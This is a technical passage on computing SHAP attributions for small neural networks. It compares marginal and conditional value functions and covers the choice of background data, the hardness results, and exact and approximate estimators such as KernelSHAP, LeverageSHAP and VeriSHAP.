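Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation but approximated it with the marginal expectation, which is exact when features are independent. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with the marginal expectation.

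Janzing and colleagues distinguish a property of the world from the number fed into the model. Age and licence-holding are correlated in the world, but the model receives them as two separate numbers, and either can be changed without changing the other. The output depends only on those numbers, so to find how an input affects the output, we should imagine setting that input by hand, which causal inference calls an intervention. Setting a variable by hand cuts its links to whatever normally determines it, so the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution whatever value we set. Averaging the model's output over that distribution gives exactly the marginal value function, which is why many papers call it "interventional". Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

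They also tested both versions on linear models, taking the correct credit for feature j to be its coefficient times the difference between x_j and its mean. The marginal version came closer to this than the conditional one, on simulated data with 3 and 10 features and on smartphone sensor data. In a linear model, however, that formula is the marginal SHAP value, so the test was almost certain to favor the marginal version.

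Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take the opposite view and warn that assuming independence may give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. In their simulation with a linear model and three normally distributed features, every conditional estimator beat the standard method once the correlation exceeded 0.05. However, they measured error against the exact conditional values, so their test favored their own definition, just as the other group's test favored its own.

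### The objection to impossible inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues ran a better test in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), because the right answer doesn't depend on either formula. They simulated 10,000 points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden variable equal to 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features reflected the opposite value. An isolation forest, which is a tree-based outlier detector, classified every point correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest SHAP values. The marginal version failed for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional version's error rate was far lower at every noise level.

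The failures occur because combining half the features of a point near 0 with half the features of a point near 1 creates a new outlier. The detector then reports outliers in coalitions where the real outlier's odd features are absent. This is strong evidence about outlier detection, but that is about the least favourable task for the marginal version, since the model's only purpose is to detect broken correlations.

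Frye and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, is older than the median. The network was 78% accurate. Its eight features include four weights and three lengths, all tightly correlated. They averaged the SHAP values for the true class over the data, which should show how much each feature adds to accuracy. One feature got a large negative value in the marginal version, as though the network would do better without it, while the conditional values stayed positive.

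### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. Marginal values are true to the model, in that they credit only the inputs it uses, while conditional values are true to the data, in that they spread credit over every feature that carries the relevant information.

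Their example of the first kind is a loan applicant who wants a lower predicted risk of default. They trained logistic regression on loans from the site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with their means, one after another. The log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was predictable, because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal SHAP value. The test is still a useful illustration, because the conditional ranking would lead applicants to change features that the model doesn't use.

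For the second kind, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. A ranking by conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than a ranking by marginal values. Marginal values also recovered more of the 40 genes than they had with the lasso when the model was an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

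With another dataset, Chen and colleagues left body mass index (BMI) out of a linear model of mortality but still computed conditional SHAP values for it. BMI got credit, and the other features got less than before. They think this could help detect bias in models that exclude a sensitive feature but rely on others that stand in for it. But anyone who reads these values as a description of the model's inputs will be misled.

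Frye and colleagues make "true to the data" more precise. If a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the conditional v(S) is the probability of the label given the features in S, so it depends on the data and not on the classifier. They checked this with a random forest that predicts LSD use from ten yes-or-no features. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 feature subsets and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest.

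Rozenfeld rejects the truce. With two features, the conditional value of x1 is the average of two terms:

φ1 = ½[v({x1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({x1, x2}) − v({x2})]

The first term is the credit x1 should get if x1 caused x2, and the second is the credit it should get if x2 caused x1. The conditional version therefore in effect assumes causation in both directions and averages the results, whatever the real relation is. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version is unsound, and that the marginal version's faults are practical, caused by sparse data and by models that extrapolate badly. This argument is convincing if a SHAP value is supposed to describe the effect of setting a feature. It is less convincing if the value is only supposed to describe how much knowing a feature helps predict the model's output, which involves no causal claim. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues,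 2020) offers a third option for people who know the causal relations among the real-world features.

Sundararajan and Najmi add an objection that doesn't depend on any view about causes. Suppose f = 100·x1 + x2, and the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Raising x2 always raises the output, yet the conditional SHAP value of x2 is about 16.1 at (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1). When x2 = 0, x1 must be 1, and knowing this raises the expected output far more than x2 itself can. A reader who saw only the two SHAP values would conclude that x2 lowers the output.

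The marginal version is usually better for explaining a particular MLP, and Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most uses of explainable AI. But neural networks are especially prone to the problem that Frye and colleagues identified with this version.

### What a trained network does on inputs that never occur

Go back to the coin, where x1 = x2 in every row, and consider the family of models

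f = x1 + c(x1 − x2)

The bracket is zero on all the data, so every value of c gives the same perfect predictions. An MLP can represent the function for any c with one hidden unit that copies x1 and another that copies x2. At the input (1, 1) the marginal SHAP values are (1 + c)/2 and −c/2.

| c | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Marginal SHAP values | Conditional SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
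| −1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 3 | 4 | −3 | (2, −1.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

At c = 3 the marginal version gives x1 a SHAP value of 2 and x2 a value of −1.5, even though the model's output on real data is always 0 or 1. When only x1 is present, the absent x2 is set to 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the model outputs 4 or 1 and v({x1}) is the average, 2.5. The output of 4 comes from the input (1, 0), which never occurs. Similarly, v({x2}) is the average of 1 and −3, which is −1.

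We can't determine a trained network's c from its accuracy, even on held-out data. We can work out what training does in the simplest case, where gradient descent fits w1x1 + w2x2 to the coin data. Because x1 and x2 are equal in every row, each update changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference w1 − w2 keeps its random starting value. If the starting weights are small, the model ends up near c = −0.5 and the two features get nearly equal credit. Reaching c = 3, as in the last row of the table, would take a starting difference of 7, which is extreme for this model. In a network with hidden layers and many correlated features, the data leaves many more combinations undetermined, and training is harder to analyze. Frye and colleagues show that if n features really vary along only d directions, there are n − d constraints like x1 − x2 = 0, and adding the left side of any of them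 to any of the model's inputs leaves its predictions on the data unchanged.

The same effect appeared in small neural networks. Two networks that predict income from census data made the same prediction for 98.5% of people and had the same test accuracy. In the second network, changing only the entry for sex had little effect on the output, and the marginal SHAP value for sex was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. Both results are correct, because the second network made little use of the sex entry while other features still carried much of the same information. Someone can therefore build a model whose marginal attributions look harmless even though it treats real people much as before.

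When an input has many features, almost every mixed input is unrealistic. For a fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, Frye and colleagues pasted pixels from one digit into another and got images that don't look like any digit. The marginal SHAP values came mainly from very large coalitions, where nearly all the pixels are original and the network can still make a sensible prediction.

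This matters only if x1 and x2 can differ in use. If they come from two sensors and one of them may fail, the output at (1, 0) is relevant, and the values (2, −1.5) are a fair warning about it. The same applies to a probe on activations when a researcher plans to change some activations and leave the rest alone.

### Estimating conditional distributions from little data

The marginal version needs only a list of rows, but the conditional version needs the distribution of the absent features given the present ones for every coalition, which we don't know. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) divides the available methods into two families, Monte Carlo and regression.

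Monte Carlo methods generate plausible values for the absent features, run the network on each completed input and average the outputs. The simplest fits a multivariate normal distribution to the training data, because a standard formula then gives the conditional distribution for any coalition. Aas and colleagues also propose an empirical method for data that is far from normal. It measures the distance D between the input and each training row, using only the present features, and gives the row a weight of exp(−D²/2σ²). The value v(S) is the weighted average of the network's outputs with the absent features taken from each row. If σ is small, only the closest rows have much weight, so the estimates are noisy. As σ grows, the weights become equal and the method turns into the marginal version. Other methods train a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder, to produce the absent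 values.

Regression methods avoid the sampling. The conditional expectation of f is the best prediction of f from the present features under squared error, so we can train a second model to make that prediction. We can train a separate model for each coalition, which for eight features means 254 models, leaving out the empty and full coalitions, or we can train a single model that receives the input with absent features masked. Frye and colleagues tried a masked network on the drug-use data, where they could also compute the exact answer. The network's mean squared error was 0.0441, and the minimum possible was 0.0436. A generative model reached 0.0536 and marginal averaging 0.0634.

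*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) recommends parametric methods, such as those that assume a normal distribution, when we know the data's distribution almost exactly. Otherwise it recommends generative methods, or regression models similar in form to the model being explained. Olsen and Christensen tested TabPFN, a network pre-trained on over 100 million synthetic tables that can predict on new tables without retraining. In a simulation with eight features and 1,000 training rows, methods that assumed normal data did very well because the data was normal, but they did notably worse when it wasn't. TabPFN was usually the most accurate method across all their tests.

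Small networks often have small training sets, and the number of rows close to the input falls quickly as we condition on more features. If the features are roughly independent and a tenth of 1,000 rows are close to the input on any one feature, then about 100 rows are close on one given feature, 10 on two and 1 on three. This is consistent with the results of Aas and colleagues, whose empirical method worked well with up to about three present features, while a normal distribution worked better with more. Correlated features leave more matching rows, but an MLP with ten features still has coalitions with nine of them present.

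Exact matching is worse. If the input's value for each feature occurs nowhere else in the training data, which is normal for measurements with several decimals, then matching on any single feature leaves only one row. Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, so averaging over every order gives all the features equal SHAP values whatever the model does, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out. They tried exact matching on data from 442 diabetes patients, with a linear model that used three of the ten features. The seven unused features got non-zero values, and after they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical values. Counting nearby rows as matches helps, but different definitions of "nearby" gave different attributions, and there was no way to tell which was right.

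Assuming that features follow a normal distribution isn't safe for probes. The film-review probe of Xie and Al-Moubayed has 116 features, so the distribution would have 6,786 variances and covariances to estimate, and activations that are mostly zero are far from normally distributed. It is also hard to tell how far off an estimate is. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), two packages that compute conditional values, shapr and xplainfi, don't provide confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional importances. A conditional SHAP value depends on both the network and the model used to fill in its inputs, and the value alone doesn't show whether it reflects a property of the network or an error in the fill-in model.

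### Choosing a background dataset

Most people will use the marginal version, if only because the common software computes it. We still have to choose the background, and it is best to start from the comparison we want to make. A random sample of all email works for explaining why a message scored higher than a typical one. If we want to know why the filter flagged this newsletter and not others, the background should contain newsletters that got through.

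*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) follows this approach and picks background rows that resemble the anomaly it explains. Similar rows should also produce fewer absurd mixtures. However, feature values that the input shares with the background rows get little credit, however much the network relies on them. A feature with the same value in the input and in every background row gets exactly zero, so it is worth checking for shared values before concluding that a feature doesn't matter.

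Real rows make a better background than their average because an MLP is nonlinear, so its output at the average row isn't its average output. In the worked network, the average of (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) gives a logit of −2.75, while the mean of the two rows' logits is −0.75. Some people save time by using k-means to shrink a large background to a few cluster centres. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that this changes the quantity being estimated, because a different background defines a different value function. In their experiments, the compressed backgrounds gave more repeatable explanations, but these could be far from the ones based on the full training set.

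SHAP's tutorials commonly use 100 background rows. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), which applies SHAP to a model of background levels in a Hubble telescope camera, used 250 and cites SHAP's documentation for a range of 100 to 1,000. With a small network, we can often use more. Ten features and 1,000 background rows take about a million runs of the network, which a small MLP can finish in seconds. Using the whole training set also removes one source of instability, since rankings can change from one random sample of rows to the next.

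If some features are nearly duplicates, it helps to look at their combined credit before their separate credits. In the coin example, the two SHAP values add up to 0.5 for every c in both the marginal and the conditional version, and only the split changes. Aas and colleagues suggest presenting Shapley values for groups of dependent features for this reason. Computing a rough conditional version alongside the marginal one can also be useful, even if we don't trust its details. If both versions put the same features on top, the choice between them makes little difference to that ranking. If the rankings differ, the features that move are the ones whose credit depends on how we treat the correlations.

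Anyone reporting SHAP values should state alongside the results how absent features were replaced. For a marginal explanation, they should say that it is marginal and give the source of the background rows, the number of rows and the network's average output on them. Readers need that average because the SHAP values for a prediction add up to the network's output minus the average.

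## Computing SHAP values by evaluating the network on subsets of features

Once we have chosen an output and a way to fill in absent features, v(S) is defined for every coalition S, and we can calculate the SHAP values from these values. The difficulty is that the number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature, but for a small network we can often evaluate all of them.

### Evaluating every coalition

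A network with n features has 2^n coalitions, and with K background rows each coalition takes K runs of the network.

| Features | Coalitions | Runs per input with 100 background rows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 800 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 107 billion |

A GPU can run a small network a hundred million times in seconds. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, timed the shap library's exact method on a network with 20 features and one hidden layer of eight units, trained on German credit data. With 100 background rows, it took a median of 9 seconds per input on a GPU, so explaining 2,000 inputs would take about five hours. With ten features, 2,000 inputs need only about 205 million runs in total, roughly as many as two inputs need with 20 features.

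Every v(S) we compute is useful for all the features. It enters with a plus sign for features in S and a minus sign for the others:

φᵢ = Σ (over S with i) [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! ] × v(S) − Σ (over S without i) [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × v(S)

This is the subset formula with its terms regrouped. It lets a program evaluate coalitions in batches, add each output to n running totals, and then discard it. Enumeration therefore need not use much memory, although some implementations do run out.

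We can also skip features that have the same value in the input and in a background row, since adding them to a coalition changes nothing. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) notes that removing players who never contribute leaves the other players' Shapley values unchanged. If a row differs from the input in 12 of 20 features, we need 4,096 network runs for that row instead of about a million. We compute the Shapley values for each row separately and average them.

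The saving is largest for yes-or-no features and for activations that are mostly zero. The film-review probe of Xie and Al-Moubayed has 116 features, and so about 8 × 10³⁴ coalitions. But with a baseline of zero, only the features active on a given sentence matter, so a sentence that activates 15 of them needs 32,768 coalitions.

Grouping features, which Aas and colleagues suggest for dependent features, also reduces the number of coalitions. For example, the columns that encode a single categorical variable can be treated as one player.

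### What the hardness result rules out

Papers on SHAP routinely describe exact values for neural networks as intractable, based on a theorem in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020). The theorem shows that computing SHAP values is #P-hard for networks with sigmoid activations, even when all the features are independent. Problems in #P require counting solutions, and computer scientists generally regard the hardest of them as harder than NP problems, which require only deciding whether a solution exists.

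Their argument works even for a single neuron, a logistic regression model that outputs a probability. SHAP values sum to the model's output minus its average output, so a fast way to compute them would also be a fast way to compute the average. The average is hard to compute even when the n features are binary and all 2^n possible inputs are equally likely. If the weights are large enough, the probability is almost always close to 0 or 1, so the average is nearly the share of inputs whose weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Counting those inputs is a classic #P-hard problem.

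The theorem describes how the worst-case amount of computation grows with n for a method that has to work on every network. With ten features, there are 1,024 coalitions for any network. Boetius and colleagues also point out that worst-case hardness doesn't determine whether the values for a particular network are easy to compute in practice.

The choice of output matters too. The logit of the same logistic regression model is linear, so with independent features each SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, by Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), analyzes many combinations of model, value function and data distribution. Some of these are easy. For example, baseline SHAP values and marginal SHAP values computed from a dataset both take polynomial time for weighted automata, which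 are models that score sequences.

The theorem also concerns exact values, and approximate ones can take much less computation. But Musco and Witter (2024) note in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that guaranteeing a small percentage error in each value is NP-hard. Such a guarantee would require distinguishing a value of exactly zero from a tiny one. For a ranking we mostly care about the large values, so an error that is small compared with those is usually good enough.

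### Averaging over random orders

The simplest approximation, permutation sampling, averages each feature's credit over a random sample of orders instead of all n! orders. The estimates are unbiased, and they always satisfy efficiency because the credits in each order add up to the full change in output.

In the worked network, x1 gets a credit of 0 if it comes before x2 in a random order and 4 if it comes after. The two cases are equally likely, so the credit has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. After m orders, the standard error of the estimate is 2/√m, so reducing it to 0.1 takes 400 orders. Each order passes through two coalitions between the empty and the full one, so 400 orders take about 800 evaluations if we don't store results, while enumeration gives the exact value with 8.

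So sampling is a poor choice for three features, but the number of evaluations it needs grows slowly as features are added. Each order takes n − 1 evaluations, and all the orders share two more. The number of orders we need depends on how much a feature's credit varies, not directly on n. If 400 orders remain enough, enumeration still takes fewer evaluations at 12 features (4,096 against about 4,400), but sampling takes fewer from 13 features on. At 30 features, sampling takes about 11,600 evaluations and enumeration takes about a billion. The main drawback of sampling is that cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many orders, because of the square root in the formula.

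Following each random order with its reverse often improves the estimates a lot. In the worked network, x1 comes before x2 in one order and after it in the other, so its credits are 0 and 4, which average to its exact SHAP value of 2. A single pair of orders gives the exact SHAP values of all three features. The same is true of any model whose interactions involve at most two features, because the feature added last gets the credit for an interaction, and reversing the order makes the other feature last. When three features interact, the middle one gets none of that credit in either order, so we again need many pairs.

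With a background dataset, we can draw one new row at random for each feature order instead of averaging every coalition over all K background rows. Each step then takes one run of the network instead of K. The estimates are still correct on average, but drawing rows at random adds further noise.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with the name SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for numbers φ₁ to φₙ such that the output for each coalition is as close as possible to a plain sum:

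v(S) ≈ v(∅) + Σ (over i in S) φᵢ

An MLP with interactions can't match this for every coalition, so we minimize the weighted sum of squared errors. A coalition of s features gets the weight

π(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full coalition, which amounts to an infinite weight. The fit must therefore be exact there, and this fixes the sum of the values at v(all) − v(∅). Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights, the solution is exactly the set of Shapley values. LIME's hand-chosen weights generally give other numbers.

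For the worked network, n = 3, and the weight is 1/3 for coalitions of one feature and also for coalitions of two, so all six count equally. The values must sum to 6.5. Since x1 and x2 play the same role, call their common value a, which leaves 6.5 − 2a for x3. The squared errors for the six coalitions add up to

2a² + 2(4 − 2a)² + 2(4 − a)²

The derivative is 24a − 48, so the minimum is at a = 2, and the SHAP values are 2, 2 and 2.5 as before. The fit behind them is poor:

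| Features present | Actual rise in logit | Sum of SHAP values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| x2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| x3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | −2 |
| x2, x3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | −2 |

Adding up SHAP values doesn't predict the network's output when only some features are present. The sum is 2 too high for every coalition that contains exactly one of x1 and x2, because the AND gate is still off.

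Running the regression on all the coalitions takes as many network evaluations as enumeration. KernelSHAP is useful because we can run the regression on a sample of coalitions, and every coalition in the sample helps to estimate every feature's SHAP value. The estimates depend heavily on which coalitions we sample. If we evaluate only the empty, full and three single-feature coalitions of the worked network, the single-feature effects add up to 4 less than the total, and we can't tell which features interact to produce the difference. The regression divides it equally among the three features and returns 1.33, 1.33 and 3.83.

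Now suppose we use one more evaluation and pair {x1} and {x2} with their complements, {x2, x3} and {x1, x3}. The regression then returns exactly 2, 2 and 2.5. From a single feature and its complement, we learn what the feature adds when it comes first and when it comes last, and the regression balances the two. Reversing an order works the same way. The shap library samples complementary pairs. When the budget allows, it also evaluates every coalition of a given size instead of sampling them and drawing some twice.

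Unlike permutation sampling, KernelSHAP gives slightly biased estimates when it works from a sample. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, compared it with an unbiased version they constructed and found that the original's bias is negligible and its variance much lower. More practically, they showed how to calculate the uncertainty of the estimates and detect when they have converged. Without this, a user can't tell from one run how much a second would differ.

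### LeverageSHAP

KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to their regression weights, which Musco and Witter describe as a heuristic. With ten features, about 20% of the sampled coalitions contain one feature, another 20% contain nine, and only 7% contain five.

LeverageSHAP, their alternative, samples coalitions using leverage scores, a standard measure of how much one row of a regression can influence the fit. Computing a score separately for each of the 2^n rows would take the exponential work that sampling is meant to avoid, but Musco and Witter proved that a coalition of size s has a score of 1/C(n, s). Each size from 1 to n − 1 therefore gets the same total share, so we can sample by picking a size uniformly at random and then a coalition of that size uniformly at random. To correct for the uneven sampling, we divide each sampled coalition's usual regression weight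 by its chance of selection.

In practice, LeverageSHAP also uses complementary pairs and never draws the same coalition twice. With ten features and a budget of 200 evaluations, it spends two on the empty and full coalitions and 20 on all the coalitions of one or nine features. That leaves 178 evaluations for the seven sizes in between, or about 25 for each. As the budget approaches 1,024, the total number of coalitions, the method approaches evaluating every coalition.

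With the new probabilities, Musco and Witter can guarantee that, after a number of evaluations that grows roughly like n log n, the weighted squared error of the fit is, with high probability, almost as small as if we had used all 2^n coalitions. The error in the SHAP values also depends on how well a plain sum can describe v. If the model is linear, the estimates are exact as soon as there are enough coalitions to determine them. Strong interactions make the estimates worse, as they did for every regression-based method in the experiments. Networks with gates like h1 are therefore harder cases than their size suggests.

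The experiments covered eight datasets. Musco and Witter used tree models, for which a fast algorithm gives the exact SHAP values, and measured the squared error relative to the squared length of the vector of SHAP values. These are the mean errors on two of the datasets with 10n evaluations:

| Dataset | Plain KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the shap library | LeverageSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
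| Communities (crime rates) | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

On Adult, pairing and sampling without repeats, both already in the shap library, reduce the typical error from about 24% of the vector's length to 10%. The new sampling probabilities reduce it further, to 6%. When Musco and Witter tested the changes separately, pairing alone cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size. The new probabilities are worth using, but pairing is the better change to start with for anyone writing their own KernelSHAP.

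### Correcting a surrogate

All the regression methods so far describe v with a plain sum. Witter and colleagues allow a better description. Their method rests on additivity: for any function f of coalitions,

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(v − f)

We evaluate the network on a sample of coalitions and train a surrogate f to predict v(S) from which features are present. For some types of surrogate, such as decision trees, we can compute the Shapley values of f quickly and exactly. That leaves the Shapley values of the surrogate's error, v − f, which we estimate by sampling.

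Suppose the surrogate for the worked network has learned the effect of x3 but missed the AND gate. The surrogate's Shapley values are 0, 0 and 2.5. The network's output is 4 higher than the surrogate's for the two coalitions that contain both x1 and x2, and the same for the rest. This difference has Shapley values of 2, 2 and 0. Adding the two sets gives the network's Shapley values, which are 2, 2 and 2.5. In practice the second set is a noisy estimate, so a bad surrogate makes the result noisier but not wrong on average.

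The sampling step uses the formula with plus and minus signs from the section on enumeration, so that each sampled coalition contributes to every feature's estimate. That formula gives very noisy estimates when applied directly to v, because the noise grows with the size of the outputs themselves. If the worked network's constant were −1,004 instead of −4, the SHAP values would be the same, but the estimates would be too noisy to be useful. Subtracting a good surrogate from v first reduces the noise, because only small values are left to sample.

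A surrogate usually fits the coalitions it was trained on better than others, so correcting it on those same coalitions would underestimate its errors. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts, train a surrogate on nine, correct it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. This technique, called cross-fitting, makes the estimates unbiased.

The method is called TreeMSR when the surrogate is boosted trees. Across eight datasets and with 40n evaluations, its average squared error was 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. It had the lowest mean error on seven of the eight datasets. LinearMSR, which uses a linear surrogate, did about as well as LeverageSHAP. TreeMSR needs enough evaluations to train its trees, and KernelSHAP is more accurate when there are few evaluations.

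For datasets with fewer than 30 features, Witter and colleagues explained neural networks and computed the exact SHAP values by enumeration. For datasets with 30 or more features, they explained random forests, which a tree-based surrogate should imitate easily. Their averages combine results from both kinds of model. Also, with up to eight features, a budget of 40n exceeds the 2^n possible subsets, so the exact values can be computed without estimation.

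### VeriSHAP

An estimator returns a number that is probably close to the SHAP value. VeriSHAP, which Boetius and colleagues present in *Verified SHAP*, returns an interval that certainly contains it, and shrinks the interval until it is narrow enough or the value is exact. It borrows its tools from neural network verification, where researchers try to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for a whole range of inputs. For one feature, say x1, it works like this:

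1. Put all the coalitions without x1 into a single group, called a branch.
2. Find a lower and an upper limit on how much adding x1 changes the output, valid for every coalition in the branch.
3. Multiply both limits by the branch's weight. Summing over the branches gives limits on the SHAP value.
4. If the interval is too wide, pick a branch and a feature it leaves open, and split the branch into the coalitions that contain the feature and those that don't. Go back to step 2 for the new branches.

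Step 2 must cover many coalitions without running the network on each one. VeriSHAP does this by letting each undecided feature take any value between its absent value and its present value, then computing the range of possible values at each layer in turn. In the worked network, x2 and x3 can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If x1 is present, h1 and h2 can each be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the logit is between −4 and 2.5. If x1 is absent, x1 + x2 − 1 is never positive, so h1 stays at 0 and the logit is between −4 and −1.5. Adding x1 therefore changes the logit by somewhere between −2.5 and 6.5.

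These limits are correct but too loose to be very helpful, because the calculation allows x3 to be 0 in one run and 1 in the other. Linear bound propagation gives tighter limits by carrying formulas through the layers instead of ranges. The logit is 4·x2 + 2.5·x3 − 4 with x1 present and 2.5·x3 − 4 without it. The x3 terms cancel in the difference, which leaves 4·x2, a number between 0 and 4. When a ReLU could be either on or off within the range, no single linear formula describes it, so the method encloses it between two straight lines. This loosens the limits in larger networks.

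Next, we split on x2. Adding x1 changes the logit by exactly 0 in the branch without x2 and by exactly 4 in the branch with it. Each branch has a weight of 1/2, so the SHAP value is 2. We needed only two branches, while enumeration would have needed four coalitions, because we never had to split on x3. With 40 features, a branch that leaves 20 undecided covers about a million coalitions at once.

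The weight of a branch is the sum of the Shapley weights of all its coalitions, and Boetius and colleagues found a formula that avoids adding them up. If the branch includes r features and has decided about s in total, the weight is

Λ = 1 / [ (s + 1) · C(s, r) ]

This is the probability that, in a random order, the r included features come before x1 and the s − r excluded ones come after it. The undecided features can come anywhere, so they don't appear in the formula.

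The program splits the branches that contribute most to the width of the interval, each on the feature along which the output could vary most. Once a branch's upper and lower limits are equal, the program adds the result to a running total and deletes the branch. It processes thousands of branches at once on a GPU. It also shares branches among the features, since the searches for different features overlap heavily.

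### How far VeriSHAP gets

Boetius and colleagues trained fully connected networks on standard tabular datasets, most with one to three hidden layers of 8 to 64 units. They explained ten test inputs for each network, with 100 background rows and a limit of ten minutes. The table gives median times. "Within 10%" means that every feature's interval extends at most 10% of the network's output above or below its midpoint.

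| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | out of memory | 127 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 27 | out of memory | 37 s | not reached |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 s | not reached |
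| Annealing | 38 | out of memory | 269 s | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached |

Enumeration was faster up to 20 features. Beyond that, it failed because the shap library's implementation filled the GPU's 48 GB of memory, which a version that kept running totals would not do. If the time doubled with each feature, such a version would take about 36 seconds for 22 features and five minutes for 25, roughly as long as VeriSHAP took. This comparison is rough because the networks differ, but VeriSHAP's advantage for exact values looks smaller than it does in the table. Its advantage for the intervals is far larger, since enumerating the sonar network's 2^60 coalitions at the same rate would take about 300,000 years.

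The 10% in those intervals is a percentage of the network's output, not of the SHAP value. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would get less than 2% of it, and an interval of plus or minus 10% would not even show whether a feature's SHAP value was positive or negative. Such intervals can confirm that a dominant feature is dominant but are too wide to rank the rest. For one sonar input, Boetius and colleagues ran the program for 400 seconds and reached 1.13%, which is still too wide to rank features of average size.

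VeriSHAP didn't produce tight intervals on three more datasets: hepatitis C (28 features), lung cancer (56) and online news (58). The number of units is a poor guide to difficulty, since the lung cancer network has two hidden layers of four units, while the sonar network, where the program succeeded, has two layers of 32. In a separate test on the mushroom data, the hidden layer grew from one unit to 32,768 and the time rose only in proportion to the number of parameters. How often the network's behaviour changes between coalitions matters more. The width of the first interval predicted well how many branches the program would need, so a user can find out early whether it is worth waiting.

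Computation time also depends on the type of unit. Computing the exact values for a mushroom input took 25 seconds with ReLU and 670 seconds with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that has no straight pieces for the method to use.

VeriSHAP found the exact SHAP values for an image classifier's output on a handwritten digit in 34 seconds, even though dividing the image into an 8 × 8 grid of patches gave 2^64 coalitions. Boetius and colleagues attribute this speed to the output being constant across many of the coalitions. The baseline was an all-zero image, so this is probably the matching-values effect again, since replacing an already black patch with black doesn't change it.

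### Checking the estimators on neural networks

Exact values for networks with more than 20 features let researchers test the estimators at the sizes where people need them. Boetius and colleagues ran each estimator 100 times on several of their networks, with the average input as the baseline. LeverageSHAP had a lower error than KernelSHAP, as it did on tree models, and LinearMSR closely matched LeverageSHAP. TreeMSR's rank among the methods changed from one dataset to the next, so its large advantage in the earlier experiments may be partly due to their use of random forests.

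They also gave KernelSHAP and TreeMSR as many samples as fit in memory on the mushroom, credit default and automobile networks, but neither was as accurate as VeriSHAP. A single run of an estimator was much faster but gave no indication of its error. Running an estimator a hundred times to see how much its estimates varied took longer than computing the exact values on two of the three networks. That comparison is a little unfair to the estimators, since ten runs would usually show the spread well enough.

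For an MLP with more than about 20 features, I expect LeverageSHAP, or the shap library's KernelSHAP with many sampled subsets, to be a safer default than TreeMSR.

 Doubling the budget and checking whether the leading values move is a cheap test of whether it was large enough.

### Models that make exact values easy

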